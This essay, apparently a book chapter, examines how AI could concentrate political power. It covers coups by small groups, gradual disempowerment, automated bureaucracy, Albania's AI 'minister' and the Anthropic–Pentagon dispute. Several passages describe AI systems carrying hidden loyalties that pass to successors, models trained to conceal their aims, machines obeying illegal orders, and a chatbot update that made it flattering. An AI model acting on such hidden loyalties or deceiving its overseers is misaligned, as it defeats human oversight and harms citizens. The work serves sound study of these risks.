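In July 2024, the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for their official acts, which makes replacing human subordinates with AI more serious. The people who carry out a president's illegal order can still go to prison unless he pardons them, so they have a reason to consult a lawyer first. If software carries out the order instead, there may be nobody to prosecute.

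## What changes when governments no longer need people's cooperation

Needing people to carry out illegal orders is an extreme case of rulers' general dependence on others. Rulers need soldiers to fight, workers to keep the economy going, officials to run the state and taxpayers to fund it. All these people can withhold their cooperation, so rulers have had to offer them something in return, such as money, public services or a vote.

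It matters who a government relies on to suppress protests. On 31 January 2011 Egypt's army, a largely conscript force, announced that it would not use force against the crowds demanding Hosni Mubarak's resignation, and he resigned within two weeks. In March, Bahrain's monarchy crushed a similar uprising with the help of Saudi troops. Many of Bahrain's own police came from Pakistan, Syria and other countries and had few ties to the protesters, and an army of machines would have none.

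### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory tries to explain what a ruler must provide in return for support. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming an important supporter, and the winning coalition is the people whose support the leader must keep. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Hussein needed only the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power.

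Suppose a ruler with a revenue of 100 needs 1,000 supporters and pays each of them 0.05. He spends 50 and keeps 50. If machines then do the work of 900 of those supporters, he pays the remaining 100 a total of 5 and keeps 95.

In a simplified version of the theory, 0.05 is enough to keep supporters loyal because they are easy to replace. Suppose the ruler and any rival must choose their supporters from the same pool of 2,000 people. A rival could promise to share the whole revenue among 1,000 supporters, which comes to 0.1 each. But once in power he could drop the people who helped him and pick others, so a defector has only a 50% chance of getting the money, and the promise is worth 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If a ruler needs only 100 supporters, the rival can promise them 1 each, but a defector's chance of keeping a place falls to 5%, so the promise is still worth 0.05.

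The size of the coalition also affects what everyone else gets. Suppose clean water for the whole country would cost 30 and be worth 0.05 to each person. A ruler with 1,000 supporters would have to give them 50 in cash to match that benefit, so water is cheaper, and the rest of the population gets it too. A ruler with 100 supporters can match it with 5 in cash, so would rather do that than spend 30 on water. On this theory, democratic leaders provide more public services because they can't afford to bribe half the electorate, whether or not they are kinder than dictators.

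Machines would not always make the ruler richer. They cost money to run, and although automation weakens soldiers and clerks, it can strengthen the engineers who run the machines. If only 200 people in the country knew how to run them, the 100 he needed would be much harder to replace. A rival might promise them 1 each, but anyone who switched sides would have only an even chance of continuing to receive it. The ruler would therefore have to pay each of his 100 supporters 0.5 to keep them loyal, or 50 in total, as before.

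The theory oversimplifies people's motives, since they also support leaders out of faith, patriotism or fear. The political scientists who developed it have accepted criticism of one of their statistical methods, but still defend the finding that larger coalitions bring more public goods. The argument about AI depends mostly on the simpler point that a ruler who needs fewer people has to share less.

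### How a small group could take power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research institute Forethought, describes how a leader or small group could seize power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, along with robots that can replace soldiers. Such systems did not exist when the report came out, and armies still consist of people.

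Leaders could have AI that is openly loyal to them without any conspiracy. A head of state usually commands the armed forces, so it sounds reasonable for military robots to obey his orders. If designers rushing to respond to an international crisis train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't settle which comes first, the robots might carry out an illegal order. Human soldiers face the same conflict, but each decides individually, and a leader can't know beforehand how many will obey.

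An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve a ministry or an army while working for someone else, most likely a senior executive at the company that built it. If the system then helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, although in early 2025 this deception was basic and easy to discover. Hidden loyalty would make political resistance less likely, because legislators and generals who would reject a robot army that openly answered to one person might accept one that seemed neutral.

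A few people could gain a decisive advantage from exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's, even without putting AI into the army or the ministries. By April 2025 only three companies had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. The number of leading developers will probably fall as costs rise, perhaps to one if a government takes over development for national security. Executives might also keep the most powerful systems from their own staff, whom they would need less once AI could do the research.

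Once a country has automated its armed forces, whoever controls the machines can use them against the government. That person could be the commander-in-chief, someone the machines have secretly been made to obey, or a hacker. A company or an official with a long enough lead in AI might instead build a private force. These scenarios are the most speculative parts of the report.

Established democracies have a strong defence against military coups because soldiers expect one another to uphold the constitution. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats coups as contests over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most back whichever side they think will win, and hardly anyone joins a plot that everyone expects to fail. Automation could remove this defence, because a machine's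 loyalty depends on how it is designed, not on predictions about which side will win.

### Leaders who are already in office

Established democracies have resisted military coups better than power grabs by elected leaders. In an executive coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power one at a time, and it may be hard to say exactly when democracy ended.

Davidson's main example is Venezuela. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in a fair election in 1998 and replaced the constitution the following year. In 2004 his allies in the legislature enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32 and gave the new seats to his supporters. But he still depended on people outside his movement. In December 2002, managers and workers at the state oil company went on strike to force him out, and oil production collapsed. Chávez stayed in power, fired about 18,000 of them and found replacements, but the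 company lost expertise that it never fully recovered. With capable enough AI, he could have replaced the strikers sooner and with less damage to the company.

Davidson gives two main reasons why AI makes executive coups more plausible. It would help a leader like this to outmanoeuvre opponents who didn't have equally good advice, and it would reduce the number of people he had to persuade. Someone who relies on a large movement has to justify each step in terms its members can accept, and some of them will balk at the worst steps.

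Weak institutions make it easier for an elected leader to concentrate power, because the leader already has lawful authority and only has to extend it. A deadlocked legislature can't pass a law about what the government's AI may do, so the president decides. A legislature controlled by the president's party may prefer not to ask how the AI is used. Voters frustrated with a government that gets nothing done may also welcome AI that makes it more effective. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch that prioritizes presidential directives and only minimally checks whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but judges let the plan go ahead under pressure from the president.

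Forethought also expects AI to cause some of the turmoil in which such leaders thrive, through job losses and new disputes, for example over whether AI systems should have rights. This seems plausible, but any estimate of the size of the effect would be a guess.

Voters can still remove a government that has weakened democratic institutions. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court and public television after 2015, but it lost its majority in October 2023 and left office that December. Thousands of people had to count the votes, and the government could not rely on the police or the army to keep it in power if it refused to go. Forethought is particularly worried about leaders putting AI loyal to them into bodies like electoral commissions, which exist partly to restrain them.

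### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone seizing it. People influence the state by voting and protesting, but also by being useful to it. The paper suggests that this usefulness is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without it. Governments wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers, so they built schools and extended political rights. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after many men too young to vote had fought in Vietnam.

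Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime earnings by $400,000. If it taxes those earnings at 30 percent, it gets back $120,000 and gains $20,000. If competition from AI cuts the increase in earnings to $200,000, the government gets back only $60,000 and loses $40,000. It may still pay for her schooling because voters want it to, but it no longer has a financial reason to do so.

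On this account, the change comes from ordinary decisions that make sense to the people making them. Companies replace workers because their competitors do. Ministries automate to save money, and armies automate for fear of falling behind other countries. Citizens still elect politicians, but their votes decide less, as politicians depend on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones mean. Strikes lose their force when nobody needs the strikers' work, and police with enough AI may be able to stop a protest before it starts.

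Governments could tax AI and share out the money. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the units of text that AI models process, urges governments to pass such taxes soon, before they lose their reasons to care about workers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution would solve an economic problem but create a political one. People would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to stop paying.

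Governments will still depend on their taxpayers for some time. In the United States, taxes on personal incomes and payrolls raise more than four-fifths of federal revenue. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models what happens when automation shifts income from wages to profits. In the model, the deficit grows because governments tax labour more heavily than capital. Cheaper public services could make up for some of the loss, but not if the government spends the savings on providing more of them. AI may therefore leave governments short of money at first. Rulers who needed money have often granted rights to the people who could supply it. This time those people might be the owners of AI companies, who are more likely to ask for lighter regulation than for a stronger parliament.

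Political rights can evidently outlast the needs that helped to create them, which is a difficulty for the theory that these rights depend on governments needing people's cooperation. Pensioners do little paid work, they don't fight, and many receive more from the government than they pay in tax, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions because they vote. The United States ended conscription in 1973 without taking the vote back from 18-year-olds.

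But pensioners' votes count only because a leader who ignored an election would face officials, soldiers and workers who might refuse to serve him. If machines did those jobs, everyone's vote would depend on the goodwill of whoever commanded the machines. A government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes may still have to obey its citizens if it needs some of them to enforce its orders. The gradual loss of influence is therefore most dangerous when combined with the kind of automation Forethought describes.

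### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from oil or another resource and asks little of its people. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago extends the comparison to any powerful organisation that uses AI in place of workers, because such an organisation gains nothing by investing in people's education or wages. In a later series of essays with the same title, Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the idea but concede that incentives alone do not determine the outcome, because cultures and institutions are strong forces too.

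Rentier states can treat their citizens well. Qataris pay no income tax and have free health care and a good chance of a secure government job. Foreigners, who make up nearly nine-tenths of the population, do most of the work, and the state can send them home. In 2024 Qataris voted overwhelmingly to abolish elections to their legislative council, after holding only one such election. Citizens of a benevolent automated state might live in roughly the same way, comfortably but with very little self-government.

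Researchers disagree about whether oil causes this kind of politics. Early studies compared countries and found that those with more oil tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil states may differ from other countries in ways unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil or minerals undermine democracy.

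In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined the same data and replied that this might have been true before the 1970s, when foreign companies took much of the profit. Once governments in developing countries seized control of that profit, oil became an obstacle to democracy, and the effect has been pronounced since about 1980. If AI works the same way, its effect on democracy depends heavily on who collects the revenue. At present private companies do, so governments still depend on others more than an oil monarchy does.

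Countries that are running out of oil provide another test. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 producers whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their scores on a standard index of democracy had risen by about nine percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers. Protests began to grow more common and elections more competitive around the time of the peak, and government revenue began to fall a year after it. Andersen, Hamang and Ross are cautious about claiming that falling production caused the change, but the scores had followed the general trend before the peak and turned upwards just as it passed.

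Oil seems to do more to keep dictators in power than to bring down democracies. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith offer an explanation in *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*. A leader who fears an uprising can improve public services, or he can restrict the press and public meetings so that opponents find it harder to organise. Restrictions also hurt business, because traders and workers need information too, so a leader who relies on taxes hesitates to impose them. A leader with oil or foreign aid can withstand the damage. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that extra non-tax revenue worth 10 percent of the economy cut the risk of losing power by about half for leaders with a small winning coalition. It made no detectable difference for leaders with a large coalition, who are mostly democratic.

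Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Guyana, which has discovered enormous reserves since 2015, is a harder test because it is poorer and has bitter ethnic politics. Swenson and Schmoll conclude in *Ballots over Barrels* that the oil has not fundamentally transformed the country's politics in the way the resource curse suggests.

Income from AI alone would therefore be unlikely to turn an established democracy into a dictatorship. But if an elected leader had already dismantled the checks on his power, that income could make his dictatorship much harder to remove. Even the richest oil monarchies still have to pay people to police the country and guard the palace, so evidence from them is a poor guide to what would happen if a ruler could use AI for that work instead.

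### Rivals and citizens with their own AI

Davidson and his co-authors accept that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally powerful AI, because different groups could keep each other in check. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) want many parties to keep access to the best models for the same reason, and they want data centres and chip production spread across several democracies. Five rival developers of advanced models signed the White House commitment in September 2026, so nobody has a monopoly yet. But companies use new models internally for months before releasing them, and that head start would matter much more if AI greatly accelerated research.

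Having the same AI model as the government doesn't give people the same power. A government and an opposition party might use the same model, but the government could afford to run a million copies at once and the party only a thousand, and the government would also control the police. The spread of AI does most for liberty when it reaches bodies that already have some independent power, such as courts, legislatures, regional governments and large companies.

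*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is more hopeful and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. The technology moves easily from place to place, and AI agents can break the law or work against the regime. They also lack the loyalty and sense of honour that strong states rely on. The regime also faces a growing number of people who have lost their jobs and have reason to be angry.

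This argument has some historical support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that a marked rise in protests, strikes and riots increased a small-coalition leader's risk of losing power by 20 to 30 percent. But all those leaders relied on human police and workers. Angry people who have no work to withhold and face security forces that don't know them are in a much weaker position than the Egyptian protesters of 2011. The argument works better as a warning to dictators about the transition, when they would have many unemployed citizens but not yet enough reliable machines.

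Ordinary people could also use AI to defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates for citizens, much like the personal agents that Bullock and colleagues imagine. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, such a delegate could have found a claimant's old payslips, spotted the averaging error and filed an appeal within minutes. If most people who received letters had appealed, the government could hardly have kept the scheme going for years.

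However, a delegate helps only where somebody has to listen. An appeal works because a tribunal can overrule the agency, and a strike works because the employer loses money. AI can write excellent appeals for a citizen whose labour nobody needs, but it can't give her anything to withhold. A government might also switch off the tools that people use to organise. It would hesitate if businesses depended on the same tools, for the same reason that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give for why governments allow press freedom. This is a reason for citizens and companies to use the same models and networks, so that cutting off one group would also cut off the other.

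### From concentration to permanent loss

Both Forethought and Kulveit's group warn that the loss of power might last indefinitely. Sienicki and Sienicki think such conclusions need more support. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), they write that "concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment." They say anyone who predicts either has to explain how concentrated influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. They add that spreading AI widely is not automatically safe either, because it may be harder to monitor and govern.

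The coup scenarios do offer an explanation. A leader uses force, and machines have replaced the people whose jobs might have let them stop him. But this explanation depends on machines that nobody has yet built or put into those jobs on nearly the necessary scale.

Gradual disempowerment needs less advanced technology to begin, but the case that it would be permanent is weaker. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people who delegate decisions may still have the right to take them back, other systems to turn to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A legislature could tax AI companies more heavily, or order an agency to rehire its staff. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. This is a good reason to expect pressure against such measures, but rich democracies have kept expensive welfare states and labour laws through decades of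 international competition.

Sienicki and Sienicki ask about the worst outcomes, such as extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. It takes less than that for a citizen to lose liberty as non-domination. She loses it as soon as someone gains unchecked power over her, even if a later government restores the checks. Restoring them can take a long time. Two years after Law and Justice left office, Polish courts still disagreed about which of their judges held their posts lawfully.

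## How decisions pass from officials to AI systems and the companies that run them

A government can give up control of its decisions without changing anyone's legal powers. The official who signs a benefit refusal and the minister who signs a regulation both keep the right to refuse, but AI does more and more of the work that comes before the signature. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss of control across a whole society. In a single office, it usually begins when AI writes the first draft of what an official will sign.

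### From a draft to a decision

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance, written by ChatGPT, about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it did not tell his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it until after they had voted. The council lost no authority, since it could have amended or rejected the text. Schneier on Security describes the ordinance as the first law written entirely by AI, and reports that by the end of 2024 a fifth of the staff in US state legislatures said they used AI.

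AI-written drafts gain more authority in offices that handle thousands of similar cases. Suppose an officer who decides disability claims starts by asking the software to summarise a long medical file. Her agency then has it fill in a decision before she opens the file, so agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes an hour. Managers notice that some officers disagree far more often than others, which looks unfair to claimants, so they ask for a written reason for each disagreement. The request is sensible, but it makes disagreeing risky for her, because people will blame her if she rejects a good recommendation but blame the software if she accepts a bad one.

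The agency then assigns fewer officers to claims, because the software has saved them time. Suppose ten officers used to decide 80 claims a day, and the agency keeps two of them to review the software's decisions on the same number. If a proper check takes 40 minutes, each officer can do 12 in an eight-hour day, so together they will check 24 decisions and sign the other 56 unread. If the software gets 5 percent of claims wrong, it will make four mistakes a day. The officers will catch about one of these on average (24/80 × 4 = 1.2), even if they spot every mistake in the files they check.

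A few years later the experienced officers have retired, and their successors have never decided a claim without the software. The law still allows them to overrule it, but few of them do.

In 2014, Polish job centres partly handed decisions about unemployed people to software. It sorted people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. The government dropped the system in 2019, after the Constitutional Tribunal objected that its rules had no proper basis in statute.

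Officials who rarely disagree with an AI system's recommendations may have stopped checking them, or the recommendations may be good. To find out which, researchers have to plant mistakes in the recommendations and see whether officials notice.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, some without AI and others with AI recommendations designed to favour one race. Without advice, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations around 90 percent of the time. They took part online and had no stake in the result, so real recruiters might have been more careful. But in an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy followed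 discriminatory advice on hiring and lending as readily as fair advice.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed written cases with suggestions from a language model, but the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions given to half of them. Those doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others.

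There is also some evidence that people who use AI lose the skill to check its work. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths during colonoscopies. Before the clinics had AI, doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 percent of examinations. After it was introduced, doctors at these clinics found one in only 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else may explain part of the fall. But the fall appeared within months, among specialists who had each done thousands of colonoscopies.

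Other research is more encouraging. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that people followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. If so, the problem is relying on advice of any kind, which ministers have always done. But a minister's human advisers often disagree with one another, whereas every office that uses the same model gets the same mistakes.

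Reviewers can catch a system's errors under the right conditions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child neglect see a computer-generated risk score when they decide whether to investigate. A technical fault once made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even when departing from the score required a supervisor's approval. Unlike reviewers who see only the software's own summary, these staff had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had something to compare the score with.

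As AI improves, human review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. If software is wrong in 2 percent of cases and an officer in 8 percent, a ministry that cares only about accuracy should not let her overrule the software. She is still useful because a claimant can ask her for reasons and a court can make her explain them. But she can explain a decision honestly only if she has understood it, and pressure on the agency to save money makes that less likely.

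### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, the government's purchasing of goods and services. Diella had been a chatbot on the government's website since January. Rama told his party that decisions on tenders would move from the ministries to Diella and become "100% incorruptible", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

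Diella is not legally a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person. The president's decree approving the cabinet left Diella out and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Three days later, Rama played parliament a video in which Diella's avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members walked out. A month after that, Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told DW that Diella was still "just a chatbot", and the government had published nothing about its training data or who supervised it.

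The government still plans to give AI a large role. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Diella is to help write the terms of each tender, set the price limit and check bidders' documents, with a human expert reviewing its work at every stage. In a speech on the thirtieth anniversary of public procurement in Albania, published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that most of the workflow would need no human intervention, but that the "competent commission" would still make the final decision using the information Diella provided. This plan differs greatly from his original promise, but it closely resembles the arrangement at the disability office, where people sign what the software has prepared.

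Rama tells sceptics that anyone will be able to review a tender by hand afterwards. He also told the same audience that many past failures came from officials' lack of expertise, not from corruption. If he is right, the officials who would have to check the system lack the expertise it is supposed to provide, and they will not get better at evaluating bids if software does it for them.

By the spring of 2026 the system still did not exist. At a press conference, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of specifications, that the World Bank had cleared them, and that the government was ready to start building. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registries, so that firms would no longer have to collect paperwork and officials could no longer tamper with it. On 17 November, more than a year after Diella's appointment, he presented a new model of centralised procurement, but the important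 parts were still only planned. AI will analyse risk, according to the headline of Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026). Kokonozi (2026) reports in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella.

The government moved power over tenders from ministries to people at a specialised body, the Central Purchasing Operator, and Rama gave it special credit for recent savings. By his figures, only 23.5 percent of Albanian public contracts attract a single bidder, compared with an average of 32.3 percent in the European Union. If these figures are right, Albania's most measurable progress came from an ordinary administrative reform.

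Prosecutors meanwhile began investigating the agency that developed Diella, the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI). They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The case covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million, and prosecutors say the group threatened competitors to make them withdraw complaints, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), published in August. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders. The agency's former director and her deputy were placed under house arrest and police have arrested two businessmen, but no court has convicted anyone.

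Even if every accused person is innocent, the case shows where to look for corruption in an automated system. A bidder can't bribe software but could bribe the people who write its specifications, choose the company that builds it or decide how it scores bids. A rule that gives extra points for a certificate only one firm holds would steer contracts to that firm, even if the software applied the rule to every bid in the same way. Whoever writes such a rule could rig every tender, while a human evaluator can rig only one at a time.

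### An AI adviser in the Emirati cabinet

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to bring AI into lawmaking. The office would link every federal and local law to court rulings and public services, so that AI could track the effects of each law and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make drafting up to 70 percent faster. In June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. In April 2026 he set a target for AI agents to run half of the government's sectors, services and operations within two years.

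These are all announcements, and nearly everything publicly known about the systems comes from the government promoting them. Formally, the cabinet keeps its authority because the adviser has no vote. The adviser's influence depends on details the government did not give when it announced the role, such as whether ministers must explain why they reject its advice, and whether they receive that advice before or after discussing a proposal. If every board in the federal government received the adviser's advice on every item before discussing it, the adviser would have more influence than most ministers.

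Few outsiders could check the amendments that AI proposes to laws in the United Arab Emirates. The Federal National Council can only advise on laws, and the rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of its 40 members. AI that proposes amendments would therefore take little power from elected legislators, who already have little. It would change the balance of power within the executive, between the ruling families and the lawyers and officials who draft laws for them.

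The Emirati state and its AI industry are also hard to separate. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Most governments have no company like G42 and must buy from companies that others control.

### What the companies control

Albania's agency built Diella on models from OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption*. A ministry that builds on a company's model can give it instructions, but the company has already decided how the model behaves in situations the instructions don't cover. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up violence against white South Africans in replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without permission. Users noticed within hours because the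 change was so crude, but a slight change in how much weight a model gives to a doctor's letter in a disability claim could go unnoticed for years.

Companies also change models that customers already rely on. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. An agency that has tested a model and explained to a court how it works may be using a different one a month later, unless its contract lets it keep the old version.

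AI companies gain more influence over public decisions when many independent institutions choose the same supplier. Schneier on Security describes how Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, has used AI for a second opinion on the ordinary meaning of words in a statute. This does little harm when one judge does it openly. If thousands of judges asked the same model, one company's training choices could unintentionally shift the meaning of laws across the country. The essay therefore accepts judges picking their own tools but warns about a single product dominating the courts.

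Sometimes a company makes the decision itself. Under a US programme that started in January 2026, firms use AI to screen requests for certain treatments covered by Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The government rewards the firms for refusing to cover care it considers wasteful, which critics call a bounty on denying care. A human clinician must review refusals, but the experiments on AI advice suggest that this review protects patients less than one might expect.

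A supplier can also cut off service, by choice or because its government orders it to. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said that it had not cut off services to the court. The court nevertheless decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative. Replacing a model that drafts an agency's decisions would be much harder than replacing an email system if the people who used to draft those decisions had left.

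Governments also know less than their suppliers about the AI systems being developed. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out that AI companies may never release some of the advanced systems they use internally. They warn that this could let power build up undetected, and they want companies to tell selected government agencies what their internal systems can do.

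### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over who decides what a model refuses to do. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out two uses of its model, Claude: mass surveillance of Americans, and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions.

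Hegseth gave the company until 27 February. He threatened either to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry, or to declare Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observed that the first threat implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger. About an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

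The government's case was mainly about democracy. Voters elect a president to command the armed forces, and Congress and the courts decide what he may lawfully do. The government argued that Anthropic, an unelected company, should not decide how the military uses the technology it buys. The Pentagon said it had no wish to spy on Americans illegally or to let weapons run without human control, but it would not ask a contractor's permission in the middle of an operation.

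Anthropic replied that the law did not yet account for what AI can do. US agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers without a warrant. Those records revealed relatively little when analysts had to go through them by hand, but AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. The company also argued that current models were not reliable enough to choose targets on their own. It accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else, but objected to being punished for declining to sell.

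Two courts issued different interim rulings, neither of which settled who should decide what military AI may do. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case, because it gave more weight to the military's needs during a war.

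Anthropic has the better argument about punishment, because if a government can ruin a supplier for refusing a request, soon no supplier will refuse. Lawfare cites attempts to coerce AI companies into removing safeguards as one reason to doubt that American institutions are ready for more powerful AI. But the government has the better argument about who should write the rules. Few people who approved of Anthropic's two exceptions would want a company's directors to block a health department's lawful policy on abortion or vaccines because they disapproved of it. A company can also change its terms, so citizens whose privacy depends on those terms are relying on the company's goodwill.

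A refusal matters more when the customer can't easily go elsewhere. The Pentagon found another supplier in a day but allowed itself six months to switch. If only one company had an adequate model, or if switching took ten years, the supplier's terms of use would work much like a law that no legislature had passed. Congress could set the limits itself, and then neither the company nor the Pentagon would have to, but in February 2026 no statute specifically prohibited either of the uses in dispute.

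### Can something that isn't a person hold power?

An agent without a mind can make binding decisions and have them carried out. In *The Handover*, the political theorist David Runciman argues that states and corporations are powerful artificial agents, and that people have lived under such agents for about 300 years. Thomas Hobbes called the state an artificial man in 1651. States and corporations can turn the work of many individuals into decisions that none of them wanted, and both outlive their members.

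Runciman thinks the important thing about these agents is that they can both make choices and bear the consequences. In 2015, for example, the British government paid off bonds that included debts from the South Sea Bubble, a financial crash of 1720. Everyone who had taken part in it was long dead, but the state still owed the money. Today's AI systems can produce a decision, but they cannot bear the consequences, because they have no property from which to pay damages and their owners can delete them.

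*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It bases this only on what the systems do, and does not claim that AI is conscious or deserves legal rights. It argues that AI already screens job applicants, approves loans and decides what information people see, with little human involvement, and that laws which treat AI as a mere product overlook this. But in each of these examples, a company or agency installed the system and could remove it. A bank whose software refuses too many good borrowers will change the software. It makes more sense to say that a system holds power of its own once the organisation using it can no longer correct it or do without it, and few if any public bodies have reached that point.

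Runciman also regards states and corporations as the best means of restraining AI in the coming years, according to *Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith's review of his history. But both are now using AI in ways that reduce people's freedom, so Smith concludes that people would have to repair these older institutions before relying on them.

The comparison leaves out that the older agents were staffed by people. Even the cruellest states in the three centuries Runciman covers depended on people who might refuse orders or disclose them, so humanity's survival under the modern state is only modest reassurance about what might happen when software does the state's work.

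### Rule by nobody

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, described bureaucracy in *On Violence* (1970) as "rule by Nobody", a system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that does not have to account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny of all, because there is nobody who can be asked to answer for what is done.

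Automation could make this worse. Suppose an Albanian firm loses a tender and wants to know why. The commission says it relied on Diella's evaluation. The agency says it followed the specifications, which were written by people who never saw this tender. The American company that trained the underlying model has never heard of the firm. All of them may be telling the truth. A Lowy Institute article on Diella quotes a joke about blaming "the bot" for unpopular decisions.

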